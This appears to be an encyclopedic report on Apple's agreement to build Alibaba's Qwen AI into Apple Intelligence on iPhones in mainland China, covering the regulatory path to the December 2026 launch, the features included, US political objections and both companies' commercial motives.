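# US–China rivalry and Apple's use of Alibaba's Qwen in China

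## The deal and the road to its launch

Apple and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, have agreed to put Alibaba's Qwen artificial intelligence (AI) on the iPhones of users in mainland China. Qwen will work within Apple Intelligence, Apple's suite of AI features, and handle requests that users choose to send it through the Siri assistant, the writing tools or the camera. OpenAI's ChatGPT has that role outside mainland China. Apple confirmed the arrangement on 31 October 2026 and set the public release for December, with the iOS 27.3 operating system update. As of 8 December, Apple had just sent out a release candidate, which becomes the final version unless a serious fault turns up. In *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026), the Chinese technology site 快科技 expected the public release the following week.

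On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, added Apple Intelligence to its public list of cleared AI services. A company needs this registration before it can offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, but registration does not launch the service, and the regulator's statement gave no launch date (Quartz, 2026). Readers could still mistake headlines such as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) for news of a launch. When Apple released iOS 27 worldwide on 15 September, mainland iPhones received the update without Apple Intelligence, and 快科技's *苹果iOS 27正式版推送！iPhone 11也能升* (2026) noted that the Chinese release notes did not mention it.

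Apple's choice of Alibaba's Qwen matters outside the technology industry because the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a strategic contest. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race". Apple needs the Chinese government's permission to sell AI features in China, and as an American company it also answers to the US government.

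### The products and the companies

Apple (2024) describes Apple Intelligence as a "personal intelligence system" that understands and creates language and images and can draw on what is already on the user's device. Its functions are spread across the phone and include rewriting emails, summarizing notifications, and removing strangers from the background of photos. Many of the models run on the device, so the requests they handle never leave it. Larger requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple's own servers that, according to Apple, use the data only to fulfill the request and never store it or share it with the company. Users can also switch on ChatGPT, which is separate and optional, for questions that require broader knowledge than Apple's own models have.

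Siri AI is a different product with a similar name. Apple (2026) announced it on 8 June 2026 as a rebuilt version of its assistant that can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, answer questions about what is on the screen, search the web and carry out tasks across several apps. Apple credited its own models, running on the device and in Private Cloud Compute. Deng (2026) reported in *WWDC 2026* that Google's Gemini model powers the new conversations. Siri AI is not part of the first China release. Apple said in June that it would not be available there "while Apple works through regulatory requirements", and it also initially held the assistant back from iPhones in the European Union.

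Qwen is Alibaba's family of generative AI models and its chatbot service that runs on them. The models are at their core large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to understand and produce language, though the family also handles images. According to Baptista of Reuters, Qwen's uses include creating text and images and analyzing documents and photos.

China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the two products fit together. Users choose whether to enable Qwen, and can sign in through Apple or with an existing Qwen account. Siri can draw on Qwen's broader knowledge for some requests, and users can also ask about a photo, a PDF or a presentation. In Writing Tools, "Compose with Qwen" generates text or images from a prompt. In Visual Intelligence, which works through the camera, users can select "Ask Qwen"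 to learn more about an object or place. Apple says it will ask for permission before sending a question, document or image to Qwen. Alibaba says it will not train its models on the requests or the answers.

Accounts of the deal differ on how much Apple Intelligence in China relies on Qwen. According to Quartz, an Alibaba spokesperson told CNBC in July that Qwen would power Apple Intelligence for users in China. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) went further, quoting Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who called Qwen the "primary system-level AI backbone". Constantin (2026), in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*, wrote instead that the features run on Apple's own models and that users can use Qwen in three places. Her version fits the details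 of the announcement better. Qwen is hard to describe as a backbone when users can leave it switched off, and no account of the October announcement has it editing photos or sorting mail. However, Apple's own models are not entirely independent of Alibaba, which helped Apple train a China-only model.

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, is also involved, but the size of its role has not been made public. A Baidu spokesperson confirmed to Reuters in July 2026 that the company was working with Apple on features for Chinese iPhone users. TechNode (2026), citing unnamed sources, described the work as an AI search function that would understand images and text and add abilities to Siri suited to the Chinese market. In 2025, iTiger's *Apple (AAPL.US) Feedback Form Leak Suggests Apple Intelligence May Soon Launch* had described a split in which Alibaba handled content moderation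 and Baidu handled Siri and visual intelligence. That split no longer matches the product, because users now reach Qwen through Siri and Visual Intelligence, among other places. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* noted in July 2026 that the companies had not revealed how they would share the work. The accounts of the October announcement in China Daily, Xinhua and Constantin's article do not mention Baidu, whose contribution may be less visible or may come later.

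### From October 2024 to December 2026

Apple released Apple Intelligence with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024. At launch it worked in most regions if the phone was set to US English, but not in mainland China. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple would use Alibaba's technology for the Chinese version. He was the first leader of either company to confirm the partnership publicly.

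Reports in May 2025 suggested a July release with iOS 18.6. By then officials in Washington had begun to scrutinize the deal, and July passed without a launch. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025) attributed the delay to the US–China trade dispute. A feedback form for the Chinese version appeared on Apple's website that November, after Washington and Beijing had agreed to a tariff truce, and the outlet wrote that Apple might soon clear the remaining hurdles. Apple then removed the form and had not released the Chinese version by the end of the year.

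The features reached some Chinese phones by accident on 30 March 2026 (31 March in China), when users noticed a new entry in their settings, "Apple Intelligence and Siri". 9to5Mac first reported this as the long-awaited launch, then corrected itself after Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, said that it was a mistake and that Apple had pulled the features. Apple blamed a software glitch, according to a National Business Daily report that City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026) relayed. 9to5Mac's correction described the features as ready for months but still without regulatory approval, so engineering was no longer the obstacle by the spring of 2026.

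Apple's approval came on 15 July, when the CAC announced the registration of seven generative AI services that run on smartphones. TechNode (2026) reported that the others included Huawei's Xiaoyi model and Oppo's AndesGPT, both from Chinese competitors of Apple. Alibaba said the same day that Qwen would be part of Apple Intelligence on Apple's four main operating systems, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset, and Alibaba's US-listed shares rose about 4 percent before the market opened. However, the registration covered only iPhones, as ChannelNews observed, and left the timing for the other devices open.

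On 8 August Reuters found a Chinese-language guide on Apple's support site for connecting Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools on Macs in mainland China. Users needed macOS 26.6 or later and their own Qwen account, and Alibaba could not use the material they submitted to train or improve its models. Baptista saw a commercial reason for the arrangement, because Apple had been losing share of China's market for AI-equipped computers to domestic makers such as Lenovo. Apple took the guide down less than a day after it appeared, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026). The October announcement repeated much of the guide's content, including the user's choice to opt in and the ban on training, but it covered iPhones and added the option of signing in through Apple.

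Apple released iOS 27 in September without the features because it still lacked a further permission. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which phones may connect to the country's networks, and some changes to what is on a phone also need its approval. On 14 October the South China Morning Post reported that the ministry had recently given Apple network access permits to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang, to the iPhone Duo, the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) cited both this report and a Bloomberg report of the same day that Apple was aiming for December. It explained that July had brought only "initial clearance", with more needed before a consumer launch.

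Apple officially announced the plan on its Chinese newsroom site on Saturday 31 October (still Friday in California). The developer beta, a test version for app developers, followed on 4 November (3 November in the United States). MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) reported that developers in China who installed it could switch on Apple Intelligence. This was the first time Apple had intentionally made it available there. A third beta came on 1 December, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026), and the release candidate followed a week later.

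### What the first release contains, and for whom

The table draws on China Daily and on the description of the November beta in 凤凰网科技's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026).

| Part of the phone | What Apple Intelligence does there | What Qwen adds if the user enables it |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Accepts typed requests, copes better with halting speech, keeps the context of a conversation | Answers some requests; takes questions about photos, PDFs and presentations |
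| Writing Tools | Rewrites, proofreads and summarizes text | Composes new content from a prompt |
| Visual Intelligence | Identifies objects and places through the camera | Gives further information about them |
| Messages, FaceTime and Phone | Translates live; also translates face-to-face talk through some AirPods | Nothing announced |
| Photos | Removes unwanted objects, finds pictures from a description, assembles memory films | Nothing announced |
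| Mail and notifications | Summarizes, picks out what is urgent, suggests replies to mail, reduces interruptions | Nothing announced |
| Notes and Phone recordings | Summarizes transcripts of audio and calls | Nothing announced |
| Emoji | Creates new ones from a description (Genmoji) | Nothing announced |

American users already had most of these features by the end of 2024. Apple's first US release included the writing, mail, notification, photo and transcript functions, and the company scheduled Genmoji, Visual Intelligence and the link to ChatGPT for that December. Live translation is the main feature on the Chinese list that was missing from the 2024 US package. Mainland users are therefore getting mostly a two-year-old product, with Qwen in place of ChatGPT.

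The largest omission is Siri AI, along with the rest of what Apple presented as the next generation of Apple Intelligence in June 2026. The dedicated Siri app, where users elsewhere can return to earlier conversations, is also missing, 凤凰网科技 reported, citing MacRumors. So is Image Playground, Apple's tool for making playful pictures, which has been part of the American plan since 2024. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still listed it as absent on 2 December. The October report on ChinaTechNews.com added that the newer version of Genmoji would be left out and that the text generation tools would be limited, but did not say how. Apple has given no date for any of these in China.

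The first release is only for iPhones. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, any model from the iPhone 16 onward, an iPhone Air, or the folding iPhone Duo. Both the device and Siri must be set to English or simplified Chinese. Older phones can run iOS 27 without the AI features. Apple says other platforms will follow once it has the necessary approvals, so the support for iPads, Macs and headsets that Alibaba mentioned in July is still only planned.

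According to Xinhua, the Qwen feature is available to people who buy a capable iPhone in China and to people whose device location and Apple Account region are both set to China. In its support page *Get started with the next generation of Apple Intelligence*, Apple uses the same criteria to identify devices that could not run Apple Intelligence before the launch, and promises owners of phones bought earlier in mainland China a "core set" of features when it arrives. The Chinese arrangement therefore does not cover an American who visits Shanghai with a phone and an account from home. It does seem to cover a phone bought in Shanghai wherever its owner takes it. MacDailyNews says this explicitly but names no source, and Apple's wording suggests the same, because the support page sets no location or account condition for phones bought in mainland China.

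## Why officials and lawmakers in Washington object

American officials raised concerns about the deal more than a year before Apple confirmed it. On 17 May 2025 the New York Times reported that the White House and congressional officials had spent recent months scrutinizing Apple's plan to use Alibaba's AI on iPhones in China. At its strongest, the critics' case is that the United States and China are competing over a technology with military uses, and Alibaba is one of China's leading developers of it. Building Alibaba's AI into the iPhone would bring Alibaba users, income and prestige, and perhaps data that could improve its models. Chinese law would govern what the software may answer and what the companies must hand over to the state. Critics also argue that Apple would have one more reason to keep Beijing satisfied, and that it had not managed to explain the arrangement to the US government.

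### What officials asked Apple in 2025

Officials from the White House and the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, directly questioned Apple executives. According to The American Bazaar, they focused on what data Apple would share with Alibaba and whether it was making any commitments to Chinese regulators. Neowin's *The US lawmakers raise concerns about Apple-Alibaba AI venture in China* also lists the terms of the agreement. The executives reportedly could not answer most of the questions. According to Neowin, they failed to give satisfactory answers on these three subjects, and neither outlet identifies a question they did answer.

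This account depends on anonymous sources. Yang (2025), in *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny*, noted that the Times had cited three people familiar with the deliberations, and that Apple, the White House and Alibaba had not commented. Alibaba's chairman had announced the partnership in February, but Apple had not acknowledged it, and a Reuters summary in DealStreetAsia's *Trump administration concerned by Apple's plan to put Alibaba's AI on iPhones* still described it as a plan to strike a deal. The executives may have failed to answer because Apple did not have final terms, or because it preferred not to disclose them. Either way, American officials presumably knew less about the arrangement than China's regulator would need to know before approving it.

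Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic representative from Illinois, is the only lawmaker these accounts quote by name. TechRadar's *Apple-Alibaba deal raises concerns over data access with US lawmakers* quotes him calling Alibaba a "poster child for the Chinese Communist Party's military-civil fusion strategy" and saying it was anyone's guess why Apple would choose to work with the company on AI.

Press accounts differ on Krishnamoorthi's other remarks and his position. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s AI partnership with Alibaba raises alarms in Washington* describes him as a senior member of the House Intelligence Committee who called the deal "extremely disturbing". Neowin's longer quotation shows that he was referring to Apple's lack of transparency about the agreement. The House Select Committee on China Democrats list him as that committee's ranking member, its most senior Democrat, for the Congress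 that began in January 2025. He may also have sat on the Intelligence Committee, but the China committee is the one that had questioned Apple. He made the remarks in 2025 while he was ranking member, 14 months before the Chinese regulator registered Apple Intelligence. The committee Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi to Step Down as Ranking Member of House Select Committee* (2026) says he announced in January 2026 that he would give up the post later that month.

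### Four separate objections

Critics had four objections, and an answer to one does not necessarily answer the others.

Krishnamoorthi expressed serious concerns that the partnership would help Alibaba collect data, according to The Decoder's *US officials warn Apple's iPhone AI deal with Alibaba may boost China's*. An assistant built into a phone can receive material that people might hesitate to paste into a website, such as a private message or a photo of a document. His warning only loosely resembles the fears about TikTok, to which 9to5Mac compared it. TikTok's critics worried about a Chinese company's power over American users, while most people who will use Qwen on an iPhone are in China, where Alibaba already has a large shopping and cloud business. The objection is therefore stronger as a concern for Chinese users' rights than for Americans' privacy.

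The opt-in terms that Xinhua reported address part of this objection, but a user's consent does not determine what happens if the Chinese authorities later demand the material from Alibaba. The officials asked about legal commitments for this reason.

Washington officials feared that Chinese AI companies could use data from Apple's partnership with Alibaba to improve their models, and that China's military might benefit, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2025). Greg Allen, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected more broadly. "We just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster," he said, according to 9to5Mac.

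If Alibaba keeps its later promise not to train on this material, iPhone users will not help improve Chinese models in the most direct way. Allen's argument would still hold, because a company can also gain money and standing from a partnership. Yang's report on the market reaction supports this to some extent. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.8 percent in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the Times report. Catherine Lim, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that American resistance put potential cloud revenue at risk and that Alibaba might delay spending on research and infrastructure until the situation was clearer. Lim was advising investors and took no side in the political dispute, but her note implies that the deal could help pay for Alibaba's AI work, though it does not show by how much.

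**Censored chatbots.** Chatbots offered to the public in China must keep within the government's limits on political speech. American officials worried that the deal would have an American company widening the reach of such chatbots. But Apple could not have offered mainland users ChatGPT instead, because OpenAI does not operate in China. Without Qwen, they would have had a different Chinese chatbot on their iPhones or none. The deal gives Qwen a larger audience, but it does not replace an uncensored service that Apple could have provided. The moral objection to an American company distributing censored answers under its own brand remains, because it does not depend on what else Chinese users could get.

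**Exposure to Chinese law.** The final objection was that the deal would subject Apple more deeply to Beijing's rules on censorship and data sharing. Unlike the first two, it would apply even if Alibaba misused nothing, so Alibaba's promise about training does not address it. Apple's long wait for Chinese approvals has since lent this objection some support. China accounts for about a fifth of Apple's sales, according to TechRadar, so such delays give Beijing leverage. However, Apple already needed official permission to sell phones in China, so the deal added to an existing dependence.

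### The claim that Alibaba serves China's military

Military-civil fusion, the policy that Krishnamoorthi invoked, is the Chinese government's effort to make civilian technology and companies serve the armed forces. If Alibaba takes part, whatever it gains from Apple could also benefit the military. This is why the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies paid attention to a deal about writing tools and questions about photos.

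In May 2025, there was little public evidence that Alibaba was helping China's military. MacRumors reported that defense and intelligence officials were examining Alibaba's possible ties to the Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. 9to5Mac added that officials had debated putting Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies on a restricted list that would bar them from working with American companies. Neither outlet described a specific service Alibaba had provided to the military.

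Some American lawmakers instead argue that military-civil fusion obliges every Chinese company to cooperate with the army and the intelligence services. If so, Apple could not have solved the problem by choosing DeepSeek, Baidu or Tencent, other Chinese companies that Neowin reported it had considered. The argument is therefore a stronger case against any Chinese AI on iPhones than against Alibaba in particular.

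In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States, and of giving the Chinese authorities access to customer data. The newspaper said it could not verify the claims. Alibaba dismissed them as nonsense, and has denied that it is a Chinese military company or takes part in military-civil fusion.

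Unlike the criticism of May 2025, these allegations are detailed, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind them. They cannot check Alibaba's denial either, and the company has an obvious interest in making it. If the claim about customer data is true, it considerably strengthens the first objection, because a company that promises not to train on users' requests could still pass them to the state.

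### Since the approval in July 2026

A limited search found no statement about the deal by a US official or lawmaker after the Chinese regulator registered Apple Intelligence on 15 July 2026 or after Apple confirmed the arrangement on 31 October. The House Select Committee on China, which had questioned Apple in 2025, was working on other matters at the time of the registration. On 15 July, according to the committee's Democrats, Krishnamoorthi, his successor Ro Khanna and three colleagues questioned witnesses at a hearing on the security of federal research. The next day, the committee's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) publicized a letter in which its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and a Democratic colleague, George Whitesides, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to authorize American purchases of Chinese memory chips.

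Washington may still object to Apple's use of Qwen, despite the lack of public statements. Officials had questioned Apple privately before the Times reported on it in 2025, and they may have done so again. Members of Congress continued to criticize Chinese AI generally, including in a November 2026 House report on American companies' use of Chinese models. But their public criticism of Apple's business with China in the summer of 2026 was about memory chips.

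### The senators' letter on memory chips

On 29 July 2026 seven senators wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, asking him to abandon any plan to use memory from two Chinese manufacturers (Senator Schumer's office, 2026). The letter does not mention Alibaba or Qwen, but it helps explain the objections to the AI deal, because the senators said why they would not accept Chinese technology even in Apple devices sold only in China.

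The signatories came from both parties. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* lists Republicans Jim Banks of Indiana, Mike Crapo and Jim Risch of Idaho, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, and Andy Kim of New Jersey. Stan (2026), in *Senators warn Apple off Chinese memory chips*, called Banks and Schumer, who led the effort, an unusual bipartisan pairing.

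The senators wrote during a global memory shortage. Demand from AI data centers had pushed up prices, and Apple had added $200 or more to the price of some Macs and iPads, according to The Next Web's *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*. Press reports said that Apple was testing chips from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and lobbying federal officials to allow wider use of Chinese memory. The senators objected to CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), both of which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Congress has barred federal agencies from buying products that contain either company's chips, starting in December 2027.

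Much of the senators' case was economic. They argued that state subsidies had sustained CXMT through years of losses, and that Beijing had used the same method to drive out foreign producers in steel, batteries and shipbuilding. They said an order from Apple would encourage other buyers to follow just as American workers were expanding domestic memory production. They also doubted that Apple would save much, since CXMT sometimes charged more than its competitors.

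The senators objected to Apple using CXMT's parts even if it limited them to devices sold in China. Once a part had passed Apple's tests, they wrote, using it worldwide would be "a single procurement decision away". They also argued that CXMT would gain revenue and reputation wherever Apple sold the devices. They reminded Cook that Apple had considered YMTC's storage chips for the iPhone in 2022 and backed away after scrutiny from Congress.

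They asked for answers to seven questions by 21 August. Most have a close equivalent for Qwen.

| What the senators asked about Chinese memory | The nearest question about Qwen |
|---|---|
| Will Apple keep both suppliers' chips out of all its products, wherever it sells them? | Will Apple keep Qwen out of phones it sells outside China? |
| How far has testing gone, and for which products and types of memory? | Which other devices and features will use Qwen after the first release? |
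| What has Apple told the suppliers about its products and plans? | What has Apple told Alibaba about its software and plans? |
| Do the chips rely on the intellectual property of American or allied companies? | Does Qwen rely on the work of American AI developers? |
| What access would the suppliers have to Apple's facilities, and what data could their chips or staff collect? | What can Alibaba collect from the requests that users send to Qwen? |
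| Has Apple asked American or allied manufacturers for more memory? | Could Apple have used a model from outside China? |
| Has Apple studied the risk that Beijing might restrict or control the supply? | What would Apple do if Beijing withdrew its approval or demanded changes? |

Apple does not appear to have answered the senators publicly. *US lawmakers ask Apple to drop plans to source chips* (IANS, 2026) cited reports that Apple gave no immediate response, and The Next Web wrote six days before the deadline that Apple had not said what it would do. On 26 August, five days after the deadline, *Apple is only the test* (Han, 2026) still described Apple as seeking to add both suppliers. A limited search found no later reply, though Apple may have answered privately.

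The administration publicly sided with the senators, but perhaps not firmly. Lutnick told the Wall Street Journal in August that the administration was "not in favor" of Apple using Chinese memory, and that he had told the company so plainly. The Next Web noted that no rule prevented Apple from buying standard memory chips from either company. Han's sources thought Washington might allow the purchases, with a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping expected in September.

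### How far the senators' reasoning applies to Qwen

The senators' argument about revenue and reputation largely applies to Qwen too. Apple is a demanding customer, so other companies can infer from its choice of Alibaba that Qwen is good enough for the iPhone. Alibaba can use that endorsement anywhere, even if Qwen runs only on iPhones from the Chinese market. Its financial gain is harder to judge than that of a memory supplier, which earns money on each chip it sells.

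Their warning that Apple could easily extend a Chinese component to the rest of the world is less convincing for Qwen than for memory chips. Replacing ChatGPT with Qwen in the United States might be technically simple, since Qwen already fills the same role in China. But the memory shortage affects Apple's costs in every market, which gives it a reason to use Chinese chips outside China, and it has no comparable reason to switch chatbots. Customers would also notice a new chatbot, whereas few of them know who made their phone's memory.

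The senators' concern about data applies more strongly to an AI model than to a chip. They asked what information Chinese memory chips or the suppliers' staff might be able to collect, a risk they would have to demonstrate. Qwen, by contrast, cannot work without receiving users' questions, documents and images, although Apple's permission prompts limit what reaches Alibaba to what users agree to send.

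Losing access to Qwen would do less damage to Apple's supply chain than losing access to Chinese memory chips if Apple relied on them for devices worldwide. An interruption in chip supplies could disrupt production and sales in many countries, while Apple would lose features in only one market if Beijing withdrew approval for Qwen. The threat of withdrawal could still influence how the company behaves in China.

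Two of the letter's arguments apply less well to Qwen. The senators started from the Pentagon's formal designation of both chipmakers, but the critics of May 2025 had no such finding about Alibaba to cite. How well that argument applies to Qwen depends on whether the Pentagon designates Alibaba too. The economic argument applies even less well. Senator Schumer's office presented the letter as a defense of American workers and the memory industry, including in central New York. Micron, an American memory manufacturer planning large investments in New York, Idaho and Virginia, had lobbied the administration against Apple's plan. No American AI company loses comparable business to Qwen on Chinese iPhones, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. This may help explain why senators wrote to Apple about memory and not about Qwen, although none of them has said so.

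Apple's decision to give up YMTC's chips in 2022 is also a weaker precedent than it first appears, because Apple could buy storage from manufacturers outside China. If it dropped Alibaba, it would have to find another Chinese partner, which would meet many of the same objections, or sell iPhones in China without a chatbot like those its local competitors offer.

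## Why Apple, Alibaba and Beijing wanted the deal

For more than two years Apple sold iPhones in mainland China without the AI features it offered elsewhere. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the private bank Union Bancaire Privée, said Apple's phones would become less competitive without an AI partner in China. Yang quoted him in May 2025, just after Washington's objections became public, as saying that Apple had "much more to lose than Alibaba" by walking away.

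### Apple's commercial case

Apple reports sales for Greater China, which covers mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The region brought in $17.54 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 September 2026, about 15 percent of the company's $114.48 billion in revenue, according to *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. In the quarter to December 2025, when holiday shopping lifts sales, the region's share was nearly 18 percent. Both figures are below the fifth of sales that TechRadar gave in 2025, and the mainland's own share must be smaller. Even so, 15 percent of the record $479 billion in revenue that Apple (2026) reported for its 2026 fiscal year would be more than $70 billion.

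Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo had already put generative AI features on their phones in China while Apple waited for approval, ChannelNews noted. When the Chinese regulator registered Apple Intelligence in July 2026, it also cleared services from those three companies and from Samsung, vivo and ZTE. If it had left Apple out, the iPhone would have been one of the few leading phones in China without built-in AI.

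China is also "arguably" among the markets with the highest consumer awareness of AI and preference for it, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research in *With China in Apple’s AI Cart, Competition Set to Heat Up* (2026). The firm estimated that people in China were using close to 95 million iPhones capable of running Apple Intelligence. Apple advertised this hardware elsewhere by promoting features that these owners could not use.

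Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave the most direct evidence that the lack of Apple Intelligence hurt sales. In January 2025 he told CNBC that the iPhone 16 had performed better year over year in markets with Apple Intelligence than in markets without it. AppleInsider took this as an explanation for weak sales in countries still waiting for the features, including China. Apple's revenue from Greater China fell by 11 percent in the quarter Cook was describing. It fell again the next quarter, and Yang reported that Apple was struggling to fend off Xiaomi and Huawei at the time.

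### Record sales without the features

Apple's sales in the region then recovered strongly, and they did so before it had released Apple Intelligence on the mainland.

| Quarter ended | Greater China revenue, compared with a year earlier | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Down 11% | Apple Intelligence new in the United States, absent from mainland China |
| March 2025 | Down 2.3% | Strong competition from Xiaomi and Huawei |
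| December 2025 | Up 38% | iPhone 17 on sale; Apple's total revenue up 16% |
| June 2026 | Up 22.4% | Apple's total revenue up 16%; some products in short supply |
| September 2026 | Up 21% | Apple's total revenue up 12%; shortages worse |

Apple's revenue from Greater China rose 28 percent in fiscal year 2026, according to 东方财富网's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of Apple's November call with analysts. Apple also sold more phones, so higher prices alone do not explain the recovery. Its shipments in China rose 24.4 percent from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026). That put Apple back in second place behind Huawei.

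Cook reported record numbers of people in mainland China switching to the iPhone in the December 2025 quarter, with double-digit growth in arrivals from rival platforms, according to *Apple posts record quarter as Greater China sales rebound* from Jiemian, a business news site owned by a state media group in Shanghai. Some of these customers came from phones that may well have had AI features. If built-in AI had been decisive for many buyers, customers should have moved in the other direction. In the American press, Oreskovic (2026) noted the same mismatch in Apple's worldwide results. *Apple’s blowout Q1 results* described a company that had beaten expectations in China by billions of dollars and was "floundering in AI".

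Cook's comparison from January 2025 also gives a different result when repeated with later figures. In the June 2026 quarter, revenue grew by 22.4 percent in both Greater China and Europe, according to MacRumors (2026), but by only 11.1 percent in the Americas, where American users had had Apple Intelligence for well over a year. The slower growth doesn't show that the features hurt sales there, because markets differ in many other ways, including the state of the economy and the age of the phones people are replacing, and China was recovering from two poor quarters. Such differences weakened Cook's original comparison just as much. 9to5Mac noted that Apple Intelligence was then available in only a handful of English-speaking countries.

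Creative Strategies' *Apple's Q1 FY25*, written at the time, gave other reasons for the 11 percent decline in China. It attributed more than half of the decline to changes in channel inventory, the stock held by distributors and shops. Such changes affect Apple's reported revenue even when customers buy the same amount. The analysts added that Chinese consumers had historically responded more to new hardware designs than to software. The success of the iPhone 17 fits that description better than it fits Counterpoint's picture of a market eager for AI, though neither firm gives evidence of why individual buyers chose their phones.

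The claim that missing AI drove large numbers of Chinese customers away from Apple therefore looks weak. Sales rose by 28 percent and might have risen more with the features in place, but Apple would have struggled to meet the extra demand in mid-2026. Cook told analysts in July that the iPhone and the Mac were both doing "remarkably better than we thought they would do", and that Apple could not get enough of the advanced chips they use, according to *One last time, this is Tim* (2026), Snell's transcript of the call. Shortages affected the iPhone less than the Mac in the June quarter, but Cook expected significant shortages of both in the next one. More orders from China would then have meant longer waits, or fewer phones for other countries.

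Apple's best reply is that the deal protects future sales. A popular new design wins customers for a year or two, until competitors release something similar. An assistant that people rely on could keep them longer, and each year Apple went without one in China would give Huawei or Xiaomi more time to get people used to theirs. One good product cycle does not refute Ling's 2025 warning, which was about what would "ultimately" happen.

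Results for the September 2026 quarter provide a little support. Revenue from Greater China was below the $18.75 billion analysts had expected and 6.8 percent lower than in the previous quarter, while the Americas and Europe beat their forecasts, according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026). This could be an early sign that the iPhone 17's appeal was fading, but it could equally reflect the shortages. John Ternus, who succeeded Cook in September, told analysts he was very satisfied with the region and credited its growth mainly to the iPhone and then to the Mac, according to 凤凰网's *苹果第四财季电话会议* (2026).

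Apple may also hope to do more than catch up. Counterpoint expected Apple Intelligence, if executed well, to seriously challenge Huawei, which cannot get the advanced chips needed for heavy AI workloads. The December release is unlikely to do that alone because most of its features date from 2024. Siri AI is more promising, but Cook said in July that Apple was only "at the front end" of the work needed to offer it in China. The Qwen arrangement gives Apple a registered service and a local partner to build on, but the regulator may not approve the next version.

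The deal could also help Apple sell subscriptions. Snell (2026) explained in *He admit it!* that Apple has begun to give subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage and services plan, a larger daily allowance of cloud-based AI features. If Apple eventually does the same in China, it could earn money on Apple Intelligence from people who already own a suitable phone. For now, those people will get the features as a free update and have no new reason to buy another iPhone, so any increase in sales has to come from owners of older iPhones and other brands.

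### What Alibaba gains

Alibaba gets Qwen built into one of China's most popular phones. Users will not need to open a separate app, which matters because people tend to use whichever chatbot is most convenient. Counterpoint's figure of 95 million iPhones is a rough guide to the possible audience at the time of the July approval. New phones have added to that audience since, but only people who enable Qwen will use it, and the companies have published no estimate of how many will.

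Some people who use Qwen on an iPhone will already be Alibaba's customers and can sign in with the account they use in its Qwen app. Others, who sign in through Apple, may think of Qwen as an iPhone feature and never visit Alibaba's other services. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in a statement carried by China Daily that Qwen would be "deeply integrated into experiences across the Apple ecosystem". The first release covers three features on one type of device, so Wu was describing where Alibaba hopes the partnership will lead.

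Alibaba can learn from the partnership even without training its models on the requests. For example, it can learn how to run its service reliably for a demanding customer.

Alibaba is probably more certain to gain reputation than users. Apple could have chosen other well-known Chinese developers, so Alibaba can present itself as the winner of a competition among them. Wang Xiaojie, the Beijing academic Xinhua quoted on Qwen's role, called the arrangement a significant step in the commercial use of Chinese models. Wang also said it was the first time a top global maker of consumer hardware had made a Chinese model its main AI system in the Chinese market. That overstates Qwen's role, but Apple's endorsement is still valuable to Alibaba.

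The payment terms are unclear. China Daily and Xinhua's reports of the October announcement do not include them or indicate which company pays the other. Apple might pay Alibaba a fixed fee or a charge for each request. It already licenses Google's Gemini technology, according to Counterpoint, though it runs the resulting model on its own servers. Alibaba might instead provide Qwen for free in return for access to iPhone users, some of whom could later pay for other services.

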